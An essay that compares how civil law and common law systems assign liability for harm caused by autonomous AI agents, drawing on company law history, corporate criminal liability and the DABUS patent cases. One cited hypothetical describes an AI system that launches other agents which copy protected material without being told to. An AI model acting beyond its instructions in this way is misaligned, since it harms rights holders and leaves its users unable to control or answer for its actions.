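# Civil law and common law on harm caused by autonomous AI

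## How do code-based and precedent-based legal systems differ?

Civil law and common law are the two most widespread families of legal system. In civil law systems, such as those of France and Germany, private law (the law on dealings between people and companies) rests on a comprehensive code that the legislature enacts and the courts interpret. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges made much of private law by deciding individual disputes, and the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. Turner points out in *Responsibility for AI* that lawyers also use "civil law" to mean private law of any kind. When contrasted with common law, the term means the code-based family.

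Both families have had to find someone to answer for new sorts of actor before, among them companies, cars and software that makes contracts. The newest is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, writing files or logging in, with little human direction. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts it with a language model that only produces text on request. An agent makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. Kolt imagines a user who tells one to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. May it use any platform it likes? May it hand work to other agents? Who is liable if someone gets hurt? (In common law an "agent" is also a person who agrees to act for another under that other's control. An AI agent does not become one merely by sharing the name.)

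Most liability rules in force are older than autonomous AI, so a good deal depends on how judges handle unforeseen cases.

### The judge with a code

The drafters of the French Civil Code of 1804 expected it to have gaps. In *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* (1801), Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues called it impossible to foresee everything and warned that thousands of unexpected questions reach the judge as soon as a code is finished. They wanted statutes to lay down broad principles and judges to settle the questions those principles left open. A judge was to follow the law where it was clear, develop its provisions where it was obscure, and turn to custom or equity where there was no law. Under article 4 of the code, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient risks prosecution for denial of justice. Article 5, however, forbids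 judges to lay down general rules when deciding a case, so a French judge must fill gaps without openly legislating.

Civil codes usually deal with new situations through a general clause, an article worded broadly enough to cover cases its drafters never saw. French Business Law's *Article 1240 of the French Civil Code* translates one such clause as saying that "any act whatsoever by man" that causes damage obliges the person at fault to repair it. A judge applying this to an AI agent doesn't have to decide whether the drafters in 1804 had software in mind, only whether somebody was at fault, whether the claimant suffered damage, and whether the fault caused the damage. Because the clause is so broad, the word "fault" settles very little by itself.

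German law limits liability more than French law does. Under section 823 of the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002), anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, limb, health, freedom, property or "some other right", on purpose or through carelessness, must pay for the damage. The list does not include pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. A claimant who has suffered only that needs other grounds, such as the breach of a statute meant to protect people like them, or harm that the defendant inflicted intentionally and in a way that offends common decency. Suppose a company's AI agent floods a booking site with requests, and a café that depends on the site loses a weekend's trade. A French court can treat the lost trade like any other damage, but a German court must first find an injury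 to a protected right or one of these other grounds.

Courts have some room to interpret even a list in a code. Germany's code dates from 1896, before clinics froze sperm. In a 1993 case, a clinic had mistakenly destroyed sperm that a man had stored before an operation that would leave him infertile. The appeal court regarded the sperm as his property once it was separate from his body, so he had suffered no physical injury and could not receive damages for pain and suffering. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for private disputes, called this too narrow, in a judgment translated in the German Law Archive. It noted that it had already given "physical injury" a wide meaning, as part of a person's right to their own body.

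Analogy goes further than this. The judge applies an article to a case outside its wording because the gap looks like an oversight and the case is alike in the relevant respects to those the article covers. An obvious candidate is section 831 of the German code, which makes a person who deploys "another person" to perform a task liable for the damage that other person does. An AI agent is not a person, so a court could apply section 831 to its deployer (whoever uses the system in their own activity) only by analogy. German courts have been unwilling to extend strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, by analogy because they think the legislature chose those cases one by one and meant to stop there.

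### The judge with precedents

An English judge facing the same problem looks first to decided cases. In the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016), Lord Neuberger explained that High Court judges must follow the Court of Appeal's rulings on points of law, and the Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court's. In his view, the law would lose its coherence and predictability without this hierarchy. Only the reasoning the earlier court needed for its result is binding. A judge who dislikes a precedent can distinguish it by showing that the new facts differ in some legally relevant way, but only a sufficiently senior court can overrule it. The House of Lords, the top court until 2009, held itself bound by its own past decisions until 1966, when the judges announced that they would depart from them "when it appears right to do so". The Supreme Court, which replaced it, does so sparingly.

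In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court explained what happens when no precedent covers a case. In 2008 Elizabeth Robinson, aged 76, was walking along a street in Huddersfield when police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer a yard away from her, and the struggling men fell on top of her. To win in negligence, she had to show that the officers owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure her. The Court of Appeal asked whether such a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable" and decided that it would not.

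The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong question. Motorists already owe a duty to other road users, manufacturers to consumers, and doctors to patients, and in such established cases the judge applies the existing rule without reconsidering whether it is fair. The judge considers fairness only in novel cases, as part of developing the law in small steps from the legally significant features of earlier decisions. The court treated knocking over a pedestrian as an established kind of case and found for Mrs Robinson.

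An English court may well have no direct precedent for harm caused by an AI agent. Counsel for the injured person might then compare the agent to a defective machine, a careless clerk or a dog that has escaped its lead, and each comparison brings a different rule. The English judge's choice of analogy largely determines which rule applies, much as the choice of code article does for a French judge.

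### Less tidy than the textbooks

Legislators make liability law in common law countries as well as in civil law ones. In Britain, the strict liability of manufacturers comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to carry out a European directive. In the United States, the legislatures and courts of each state both make liability rules, with occasional intervention by Congress, according to Smith and Neznamov's *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (2019).

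French and German judges have also made a great deal of law. A judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's top court for private disputes, binds nobody beyond the case, but lower courts follow its settled positions because a judge who departs from them risks reversal. According to a course by the French online law faculty UNJF, French courts built a principle of liability for things in a person's custody from one clause of what is now article 1242. The University of Texas School of Law's *German Legal Materials* groups German decisions under headings such as nervous shock, wrongful life, cable cases and informed consent, none of which a reader could guess from the text of section 823. Portalis and his colleagues thought it fortunate that a judge must, in a sense, decide today as judges decided yesterday.

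The two systems still differ in how a ruling settles a question. One Supreme Court decision immediately binds every lower court in England. In France, a position becomes settled through repeated rulings, and an appeal court can resist it for a while. Top courts also differ in how many cases they take. Lord Reed, the UK Supreme Court's president, explained in a speech (Reed 2026, *What do Supreme Court judges do all day*) that litigants need permission for a final appeal in common law countries but not in Italy. Common law top courts therefore issue few rulings, each of which has a large effect.

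Some places belong to both families. Louisiana and Quebec have civil codes within common law countries. Quebec's current code came into force in 1994, replacing one that had lasted more than 125 years, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Out of the Shadows*. Scotland has no civil code, but much of its private law has Roman roots. In *Willers*, Lord Neuberger reported the traditional view that House of Lords judgments in English appeals are at most highly persuasive in Scotland.

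German judges have no binding precedents on most questions, but they do on the meaning of European Union directives. A directive is an EU law that requires each member state to reach a given result through its own legislation. The German code opens with a list of 13 directives that it implements, on matters from package travel to electronic commerce. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what a directive means, and national courts must follow its interpretation.

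### Who answers, and for what

Under either system, a person harmed by an AI agent needs to know whom they can sue, what standard the court will apply to that defendant, and who has to prove what.

A defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. AI agents do not have that status in France, Germany, England or the United States, so the claimant must sue the developer who built or supplied the system, the deployer, or perhaps an individual user. Rules of attribution determine when an act or statement counts in law as that of a particular person. For example, under section 31 of the German Civil Code, an association must pay for damage that a board member causes while carrying out its business, if the act gives rise to liability.

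The ordinary standard is fault liability, under which defendants must compensate only if they were careless or acted on purpose. In an American negligence claim, the injured person must show a duty, a breach of it, a causal link, harm within the scope of liability, and legally recognised damage. Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness. Smith and Neznamov count eight situations in which reasonable conduct can still lead to liability in Russia or the United States, including abnormally dangerous activities and harm by certain animals. Two others matter most for AI. Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. Under product liability, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defective product. The EU's original product liability directive, from 1985, counted manufacturers, component makers and any firm that put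 its own name on the product as producers. Lawyers argued for decades over whether software was a product.

The burden of proof can decide a case even when the known facts are undisputed. When an employee injures a stranger at work, a German employer can avoid liability under section 831 by proving that it took due care in choosing the employee and, where relevant, in providing equipment and managing the work, or that the damage would have happened anyway. Article 1242 of the French code, in the version translated by French Business Law, lets parents and craftsmen avoid liability by proving that they could not have prevented the harm, but does not extend that defence to employers. If courts treated AI agents like employees, a careful German deployer might owe nothing for harm that an equally careful French deployer would have to compensate in full.

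Access to evidence also matters, since the developer or deployer usually holds the records of what an agent did. Smith and Neznamov found the liability rules of Russia, a code country, and the United States "strikingly similar", though they admitted they could not fully explain why. But an American claimant can demand vast amounts of information from the other side before trial, at great expense, while in Russia this stage is a formality and litigation is quicker and cheaper. A comparison of two countries cannot establish how the two legal families differ in general, but it gives reason to doubt that similar rules give injured people similar chances of success.

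### Timeliness and coherence

Timeliness is how long a system takes from the first known dispute or harm to a rule that binds its courts. That period ends when a statute on the point takes effect, or when a court gives a ruling that lower courts must follow or, as in France, reliably do follow. Trial judgments and bills do not count. The judicial route can be slow. Mrs Robinson fell in July 2008, and the Supreme Court did not rule until February 2018, even though its judges thought long-established principles could mostly answer the issues. Asking the legislature each time does not avoid delay. French courts did this in the 1790s when they found the law missing or obscure, and Portalis and his colleagues complained of disastrous delays for the parties.

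A legal system is coherent if its courts decide similar cases alike and consistently with its other rules. Two signs of coherence are that courts of the same rank reach the same result on similar facts and that new rules fit related ones. For example, if a firm must pay when its clerk sends a customer's money to the wrong account but not when its AI agent makes the same mistake, someone should be able to explain the difference.

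The same rule can make a legal system more timely and less coherent. In *Anns* (1977), the House of Lords tried to settle when a duty of care exists in any situation. Foreseeable harm created a duty at first sight, which the defendant could escape only for reasons of public policy. This gave courts a ready answer in new situations, but the test was too generous to claimants. The courts spent years trying to contain claims, above all for pure economic loss and against public authorities. In 1990 the House of Lords overruled *Anns* and, in another case, *Caparo*, returned to extending the duty by analogy with earlier cases. Legislators run the same risk. Portalis and his colleagues advised them to be sparing with novelty, because theory can show the advantages of a new institution but only practice reveals all its drawbacks.

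Waiting does not guarantee good decisions either. In *Caparo*, Lord Bridge explained that "fair, just and reasonable" was a convenient label and not a test, but twenty-four years later the Court of Appeal applied it as a test to Mrs Robinson's claim.

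## How did each system make companies answerable?

A company acts through people, who may drive a cart into someone or send a misleading letter on its behalf. A legal system therefore has to decide whether the injured person can sue the company itself, and whose acts count as the company's. England, the United States, France and Germany have all had to answer both questions, and their history gives a first test of the timeliness and coherence of civil law and common law.

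### Who created the business company

Until the 1840s, an English business could become a legal person only through a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament. Most large ventures had neither and traded as partnerships, so a creditor might have to sue hundreds of members, and the membership kept changing. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 let founders incorporate by registering, but members remained personally liable for the company's debts. The Limited Liability Act 1855 capped each member's loss at the value of their shares, at first only in companies with at least 25 members, a minimum that had fallen to seven by 1862.

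France took much the same route. Under the Commercial Code of 1807, the founders of a *société anonyme*, a company owned through shares, needed government permission. A law of 24 July 1867 removed that requirement for nearly all such companies, again with a minimum of seven members. The North German Confederation dropped its permission requirement in 1870. New York had let manufacturers incorporate by filing papers as early as 1811, and other American states followed during the century. In both civil law and common law systems, legislatures opened incorporation to anyone who met the conditions.

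In 1769 the British Crown granted a charter to the trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and in 1816 the state legislature rewrote it without the trustees' consent. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, that the Revolution had not dissolved it, and that the Constitution barred the state from impairing it. Chief Justice Marshall's opinion also described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) complains that corporate lawyers have found "talismanic meaning" in that passage. The complaint is fair, since the Crown's charter had already made the college a legal person, and the court was deciding how far a legislature could interfere afterwards. Justice Story pointed out in the same case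 that a state could easily avoid even that limit by reserving the right to amend a charter when granting it, and states began to do so.

The best-known English case on companies ended with judges refusing to add anything to a statute. Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel for over thirty years when, in July 1892, he sold his business to a new company. Its seven members were Salomon, his wife and five of their children, and he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company also owed him £10,000 on debentures, which ranked him ahead of ordinary creditors. After a slump and strikes, the company collapsed and the unsecured creditors got nothing. The trial judge thought the company was Salomon under another name and ordered him to cover £7,733 of its debts. The Court of Appeal reached the same result because it thought Parliament had never meant a single trader to shelter behind six nominal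 members.

The House of Lords unanimously reversed this in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897. The Companies Act 1862 required seven members with at least one share each, but it did not say how independent they had to be or how much each should own. For Lord Halsbury, "the sole guide must be the statute itself". He also found the trial judge's reasoning contradictory, because if the company existed, the business belonged to it, and if it did not, there was nobody to act as Salomon's agent. Lord Herschell conceded that Parliament might not have foreseen a one-man company, "but we have to interpret the law, not to make it". Textbooks usually attribute this deference to the statute's text to judges in civil law countries.

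Lord Herschell also gave a practical justification. He argued that nobody has to trust a limited company, and that anyone can look up its capital and shareholders before doing so. That is reasonable for a leather merchant deciding whether to trade with the company, but not for a pedestrian hit by its van or a stranger whose files its AI agent deletes, because neither chose to deal with it. In all four countries, limited liability normally protects the shareholders against their claims too. If a group runs its AI agents through a subsidiary with little money, an injured person may have an obvious defendant and still go without compensation, unless there is insurance or a separate claim against another company in the group.

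### Judges who went beyond the code

French judges were more willing than the House of Lords to recognise new legal persons. The Civil Code of 1804 had no article making the ordinary civil partnership a legal person, but the Cour de cassation recognised it as one in 1891. The court went further in 1954, in a case brought by the plant committee at the Saint-Chamond steelworks. Post-war legislation had set up elected staff committees in larger firms and had expressly given legal personality to the company-wide committees, but not to those of individual plants. An appeal court had therefore dismissed the plant committee's lawsuit.

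The Cour de cassation reversed that decision on 28 January 1954. It held that legal personality belongs in principle to any group that can express itself collectively in defence of lawful interests that deserve legal protection, and that statute does not create it. The legislature may withhold personality from a particular category of groups, but a group does not need the legislature's permission to have it. French scholars had long argued over whether a legal person is a fiction created by statute or a reality that the law acknowledges. *Comité d'établissement Saint-Chamond* (2011), a note on the French law site mafr.fr, interprets the ruling as adopting the second view. Marshall had called a corporation "the mere creature of law", and Lord Halsbury had called a company an "artificial creation of the Legislature". The French court, in a civil law country, was claiming more power for judges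 than either of these common law judges had.

The ruling was less radical in practice than its wording suggested, because the legislature had created the plant committees and the judges only gave them legal personality. The principle still mattered after a fatal accident at the steelmaker Solmer, when management and the health and safety committee could not agree on an expert and the company took every member of the committee to court. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted this because it thought the committee was not a legal person. In 1991 the Cour de cassation repeated the 1954 formula, held that the committee was a legal person, and quashed the judgment. The legislature has since adopted the same solution in *Article L2316-25 of the French Labour Code*, which gives legal personality to workplace committees in companies with at least fifty employees.

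The principle did not extend to groups of companies. In 2004 the French companies of the insurer Generali signed an agreement with every representative union but one, under which the group would count as a single employer. The dissenting union sued. The group had common management and shared staff representatives, so it arguably met the 1954 test. The Cour de cassation decided in December 2008 that the group was not a legal person, because recognising it as one unit for staff representation did not replace the separate companies inside it. The distinction is defensible, since a committee speaks for one set of employees while a group contains companies with their own debts and interests, but it shows how much judgment the broad 1954 test leaves to the court.

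German judges took longer to reach a similar point. Lawyers or doctors who share a practice, and building firms that join forces for one project, often form a partnership under the Civil Code (*Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts*). The first draft of the code treated it as a mere contract between the partners. The second drafting commission gave it jointly held assets but deliberately left its legal nature open, because scholars disagreed about the theory of joint ownership. For a century afterwards, a creditor generally had to sue every partner.

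This changed with a lawsuit over a bill of exchange for 90,000 marks. A construction consortium, organised as a partnership of this kind, had accepted the bill, and the holder sued for payment. The trial court in Ansbach ordered the consortium and its partners to pay. The appeal court in Nuremberg dismissed the claim against the consortium because it considered that a partnership could not be a party to a lawsuit. On 29 January 2001 the Federal Court of Justice gave up its earlier case law and held that a partnership that takes part in legal dealings can have its own rights and duties, and to that extent can sue and be sued in its own name. It is still not a *juristische Person*, the German term for bodies such as companies and registered associations, but a creditor can now treat it much like one.

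The judges gave largely practical reasons, printed in HVBG's *Zur Haftung einer Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts* (2001), a bulletin of Germany's accident insurers. The code had gaps and its drafters had not wanted to commit themselves, so the court could choose an answer that suited practical needs. If only the partners had rights and duties, they would have to renew every long-term contract whenever one of them left. A partnership that grew large enough automatically became a commercial partnership, and on the old theory its property would then change owners on a date nobody could determine. The legislature had also already allowed partnerships to go through insolvency. The *German Law Journal*, in *Federal Court of Justice (BGH) hands down landmark judgment* (2001), called the decision a "radical novelty", but added that the court had been moving this way for some time, for instance by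 letting partnerships issue cheques.

In 2009 the same court let partnerships appear in the land register. The ministry's later draft bill, *RefE Personengesellschaftsrecht*, described these rulings as a response to a need in practice. They also created problems. Bischof's *Das neue Gesellschaftsregister für GbRs nach dem MoPeG* (2024) reports that practice had come partly to contradict the code's model, and that the lack of a public register of partnerships hampered dealings with them. The courts could not set up a register in which buyers check who may sign for a partnership, but the legislature did so in a reform published in August 2021. The new section 705(2) of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2024, expressly confirms the partnership's legal capacity, according to the University of Marburg's *MoPeG nach Art. 82 GG ausgefertigt und verkündet*. *„Neues“ Personengesellschaftsrecht*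 (2024), a notice by the Forschungsstelle für Anwalts- und Notarrecht, a research centre in Münster, says that on this point the reform codified what judges had already established.

### Companies as criminals

In a claim for damages, the seniority of the employee at fault seldom matters, because employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness (in Germany, unless they prove due care). It is harder to hold a company criminally liable, because most serious offences require a guilty mind and a company has no mind of its own.

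The United States adopted a broad rule early. In the Elkins Act of 1903, Congress banned secret railway rebates and provided that an employee's act within the scope of the job counted as the railway's own. After a jury convicted the New York Central railroad of paying rebates on sugar shipments, the company argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1909. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article on fault and AI systems, cites the case both for rejecting the idea that corporations cannot commit crimes and for bringing vicarious liability (*respondeat superior*) into criminal law. But Congress had written the attribution rule, and the Court only had to decide whether it was constitutional. Federal courts later applied the same approach to offences whose statutes had no such provision.

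England took the opposite approach in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and charged a customer the full price, because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. Under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords held that the manager was another person, because only those who represented the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case, counted as the company for this purpose.

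Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that in practice the old rule required prosecutors to prove that board members were involved, which they often struggled to do. A two-director firm was easy to prosecute, but in a large company with responsibility spread over many departments, there might be nobody senior enough who knew enough. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) acknowledges that the rule put small firms at a disadvantage.

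Parliament worked around the rule for years before replacing it. The Bribery Act 2010 made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people acting for it, unless it had adequate procedures in place. Similar offences followed in 2017 for helping others to evade tax and in 2023 for fraud. From 26 December 2023, a company also committed an economic crime if a senior manager committed it within the actual or apparent scope of their authority (HSF Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*). Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends this to every criminal offence, for conduct from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant part in running, or in decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, whatever their job title.

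In some respects the new rule is harsher than the American one. British prosecutors, unlike American ones, need not show that the employee meant to benefit the company. Good compliance procedures are no defence either. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. The old test remains available as an alternative, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq. How much will change is disputed. In its factsheet, the government put the cost to business as low because the changes "largely codify what already exists in law", whereas Slaughter and May call the reform an extraordinary shift. The courts have had no chance to settle the matter, because by May 2026 prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the test.

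French judges readily recognised staff committees, but they would not convict companies on their own initiative. In 1883 the Cour de cassation held that a fine is a punishment, and that a company, which could owe only damages, could not incur one unless a statute provided for it. This caution is understandable, because courts may punish only what was already an offence when the defendant did it. Article 121-2 of the new Penal Code, in force from March 1994, made companies and other legal persons, apart from the state, criminally liable for offences that their organs or representatives commit on their behalf. At first this covered only offences for which a statute specifically provided it, but a law of 2004 removed that restriction with effect from 31 December 2005. The courts then wavered over how precisely a judgment must identify the person who acted. In 2006 the Cour de cassation upheld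 a conviction that named nobody, reasoning that only the company's organs or representatives could have committed the offence, but by 2012 it again required identification.

Germany still has no corporate criminal liability in the strict sense. Its authorities instead impose administrative fines on companies when managers commit offences or fail to supervise staff. In 2018 Volkswagen accepted a fine of €1 billion over diesel emissions, of which €5 million was the penalty and the rest removed the company's gains. In 2020 the government proposed a separate system of sanctions that would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover for the biggest groups and required prosecutors to investigate, which existing law leaves to their discretion. The coalition parties could not agree on the bill, and it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2021.

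### How long it took, and how well it fits

| Year | Country | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1819 | United States | States may not rewrite a charter without consent | Supreme Court |
| 1844, 1855 | England | Incorporation by registration, then limited liability | Parliament |
| 1867 | France | Share companies no longer need permission | Legislature |
| 1896 | England | A one-man company is separate from its owner | House of Lords, applying an 1862 Act |
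| 1909 | United States | A railway is criminally liable for its employees' acts | Supreme Court, upholding a 1903 Act |
| 1954 | France | Groups can be legal persons without a statute | Cour de cassation |
| 1971 | England | Only top management's crimes are the company's | House of Lords |
| 1994, 2005 | France | Corporate crime for some offences, then for all | Legislature |
| 2001 | Germany | Partnerships can have rights and duties of their own | Federal Court of Justice |
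| 2023, 2026 | United Kingdom | Senior managers' crimes count, first economic ones, then all | Parliament |
| 2024 | Germany | The Civil Code confirms the 2001 ruling | Legislature |

The rulings on who counts as a legal person that relied least on legislation came from France and Germany. In England and the United States, statutes established much of what is usually credited to the common law. The landmark English ruling of 1896 strictly applied the wording of a statute.

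Neither system was consistently faster. Judges could be quick once a dispute reached the courts. The German consortium case went from trial judgment to a ruling by the top court in fourteen months, and Salomon's company was little more than four years old when the House of Lords decided his case. But the German question had been open since the 1890s, when the code's drafters chose not to settle it, so counted from then, the answer took about a century. The legislature took another 23 years to put it into the code. English law had a binding rule on corporate crime in 1971, but Parliament took 52 years to replace it, and then only for economic crimes. In France, the new Penal Code came 111 years after the ruling of 1883. These are landmark cases, which tend to end long disputes, so they may make both systems look slower than they are on ordinary questions.

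The English rule on crime also lacked coherence. A supermarket chain had to compensate a customer whom its store manager carelessly injured, but could escape conviction when the same manager's carelessness led to an offence. Two firms whose staff behaved identically could be treated differently because one had a longer chain of command. The piecemeal reform created another inconsistency, because between December 2023 and June 2026 a senior manager below board level could make the company guilty of fraud but not of harassment. By contrast, the German partnership rulings treated partnerships consistently with other businesses, but left a code whose text no longer matched the law.

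For AI agents, the most important feature of these criminal rules is that all four countries attribute a crime to a company through a person: an employee in the United States, a senior manager or director in the United Kingdom, an organ or representative in France, a manager in Germany. An AI agent is none of these. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material without being told to. Everyone involved can plausibly deny having foreseen or intended the copying. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts treat the system's observable features, namely its goals, its capacity to predict consequences and its safeguards, as evidence of how culpable the people behind it were. Courts would still have to look for a responsible human, which is not always necessary to hold a company liable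 for damages.

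## Would either system make an AI agent a legal person?

If an AI agent were a legal person, someone it harmed could sue the agent itself, and the court would not have to find that a human had been careless. No country's law treats AI agents as legal persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has ruled on the question, it classes AI systems as objects, not holders of rights and duties. Many of the rulings concern patents and copyright, because one man has brought much the same claim to offices and courts around the world.

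### One claim, many courts

Stephen Thaler, a Missouri computer scientist, says that his AI system DABUS devised a new food container and an emergency light without human help. From 2018 he applied for patents on them in many countries, naming DABUS as the inventor and himself as its owner. Because the applicant, the machine and most of the arguments stayed the same, the cases allow an unusually close comparison between legal systems.

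Thaler's British patent applications failed in the UK Supreme Court in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (20 December 2023). The Patents Act 1977 gives the right to a patent to the inventor or to someone who claims through the inventor, and the court unanimously held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court held that this rule covers only physical things, which inventions are not. It stressed that it was interpreting the statute, not deciding whether machine-made inventions ought to be patentable.

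The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit had reached the same result in *Thaler v. Vidal* on 5 August 2022. Congress had defined an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human, and had written "himself or herself" without adding "itself". Thaler argued that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation. The court called this argument speculative and said it could not override the statute's clear wording in any case. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2023.

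Thaler briefly won in Australia, where a single judge of the Federal Court of Australia accepted DABUS as an inventor on 30 July 2021. The judge reasoned that "inventor", like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", can describe a person or a machine, that no provision expressly excluded machines, and that the patent Act's stated purpose was to promote innovation. Five judges of the same court reversed him on 13 April 2022 in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). Under the Act, anyone other than the inventor must get the right to a patent from the inventor, for instance by assignment, and something without a legal identity cannot assign anything. The five judges also thought he had started from a policy he found desirable and read it into the statute. Bird & Bird's *AI patent 'inventor' hopes dashed by Australian High Court* reports that Australia's top court refused a further appeal that November.

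South Africa's patent office is the only one in the world to have granted the patent with DABUS as inventor. Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* dates the grant to 28 July 2021, two days before the first Australian ruling. The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) considers the grant's significance overblown, because South Africa does not examine who the inventor of such an application really is. The Conversation's *In a world first, South Africa grants a patent listing AI as the inventor* disagrees, arguing that the grant fits the government's recent innovation policies. Without reasons from a court, it is hard to say which is right. The grant would not represent either legal family anyway, because South African private law mixes uncodified Roman-Dutch law with English law.

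Germany's top civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, agreed in *DABUS* (11 June 2024) that only a human can be an inventor, and cited British, American, Australian and New Zealand rulings in support. Its own reason was that an inventor acquires rights, including a personal right to recognition, that a machine cannot hold. But the court accepted Thaler's fallback, which named him as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The judges held that a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the result, even if the AI did most of the work. They relied on scientific opinion that no system yet searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence.

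A Swiss court took a similar view a year later. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), states that a person who contributes substantially to the AI's processing, recognises the outcome as a patentable invention and applies for protection also qualifies as the inventor. Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* explains that Thaler qualified because he had trained DABUS, given it data and recognised what it produced.

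In England, Thaler failed on the same facts. Two days after losing in the Supreme Court, he named himself as inventor on a related application. In a statement quoted in Mondaq's *Thaler's AI patent application confirmed as deemed withdrawn in the UK*, he wrote that he had built, trained and used DABUS, but he still maintained that it had conceived the invention independently. In September 2025 the High Court held that the form was obviously defective because Thaler plainly did not believe what he had stated on it. The judge refused him permission to appeal that November, according to NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025).

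| Country | Ruling | Can an AI be the inventor? | Can Thaler be named instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | July 2021 (patent office) | Yes, without examination | Did not arise |
| Australia | April 2022 | No, reversing a ruling of July 2021 | Left open |
| United States | August 2022 | No | Not decided |
| United Kingdom | December 2023, September 2025 | No | No, because he denied inventing it |
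| Germany | June 2024 | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | June 2025 | No | Yes |

The two families agreed almost completely on whether an AI can be an inventor. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) reports that Japan, another code country, joined them in January 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence about legal families than it looks, though, because patents come from statutes in common law countries too. The English and American judges were interpreting statutes, as German judges routinely do, so the cases are little guide to how either family would extend liability for harm, where English judges reason from precedent.

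The disagreement over Thaler himself is more relevant to accountability. The German and Swiss courts looked for a human whose contribution was large enough to count and found one, while the English courts accepted Thaler's claim that there was none. The IPKat notes that others are certainly filing applications that name a human for inventions an AI made, and they escape this scrutiny. Two applicants with identical inventions can therefore fare differently in England because one is more candid, which is hard to call coherent. The High Court recognised that Thaler's honesty had counted against him. Still, his refusal to name himself explains much of the contrast between the courts. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the UK Supreme Court noted that the outcome might have been different had he named himself from the start.

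If courts applied the German reasoning to damages, claimants would benefit, because a deployer could not avoid liability merely by saying that the agent did most of the work. But the judges left open which human counts. It might be the manufacturer or owner of the system, or only someone closer to the result, such as the person who trained it, started the search or chose among its proposals. This vagueness is less of a problem in patent law, where somebody usually wants the credit, than in damages cases, where the developer, owner and user each have a reason to blame one of the others.

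The common law courts were slightly faster. From Thaler's filing to a ruling that bound lower courts, Australia took two years and seven months, the United States about three years, and England just under three, counting to the Court of Appeal's ruling against him in September 2021. Germany took four years and eight months, but most of the difference comes from the ordinary delay of a further appeal. Its specialist patent court had taken only two years to reach the result that the top court later upheld.

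Thaler's American copyright claim ended the same way. He tried to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", as the unaided work of his "Creativity Machine" (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The appeal court's ruling therefore stands, but the justices can still consider human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

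Being named as an inventor would not have made DABUS a legal person. The Australian judge who accepted it as one said that it could neither apply for a patent nor own one, and the South African patent belongs to Thaler. Thaler wanted DABUS named as the inventor and the patents for himself, and nobody proposed that DABUS should pay for anything.

### How rivers became persons

Some things that are neither humans nor companies have become legal persons, including four rivers. In November 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that the Atrato, which illegal gold mining had polluted with mercury, had rights to protection and restoration. It ordered the government to appoint a guardian for the river together with the riverside communities. In March 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes who had fought over it in the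 courts since the nineteenth century. The same month, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and put state officials in charge of them.

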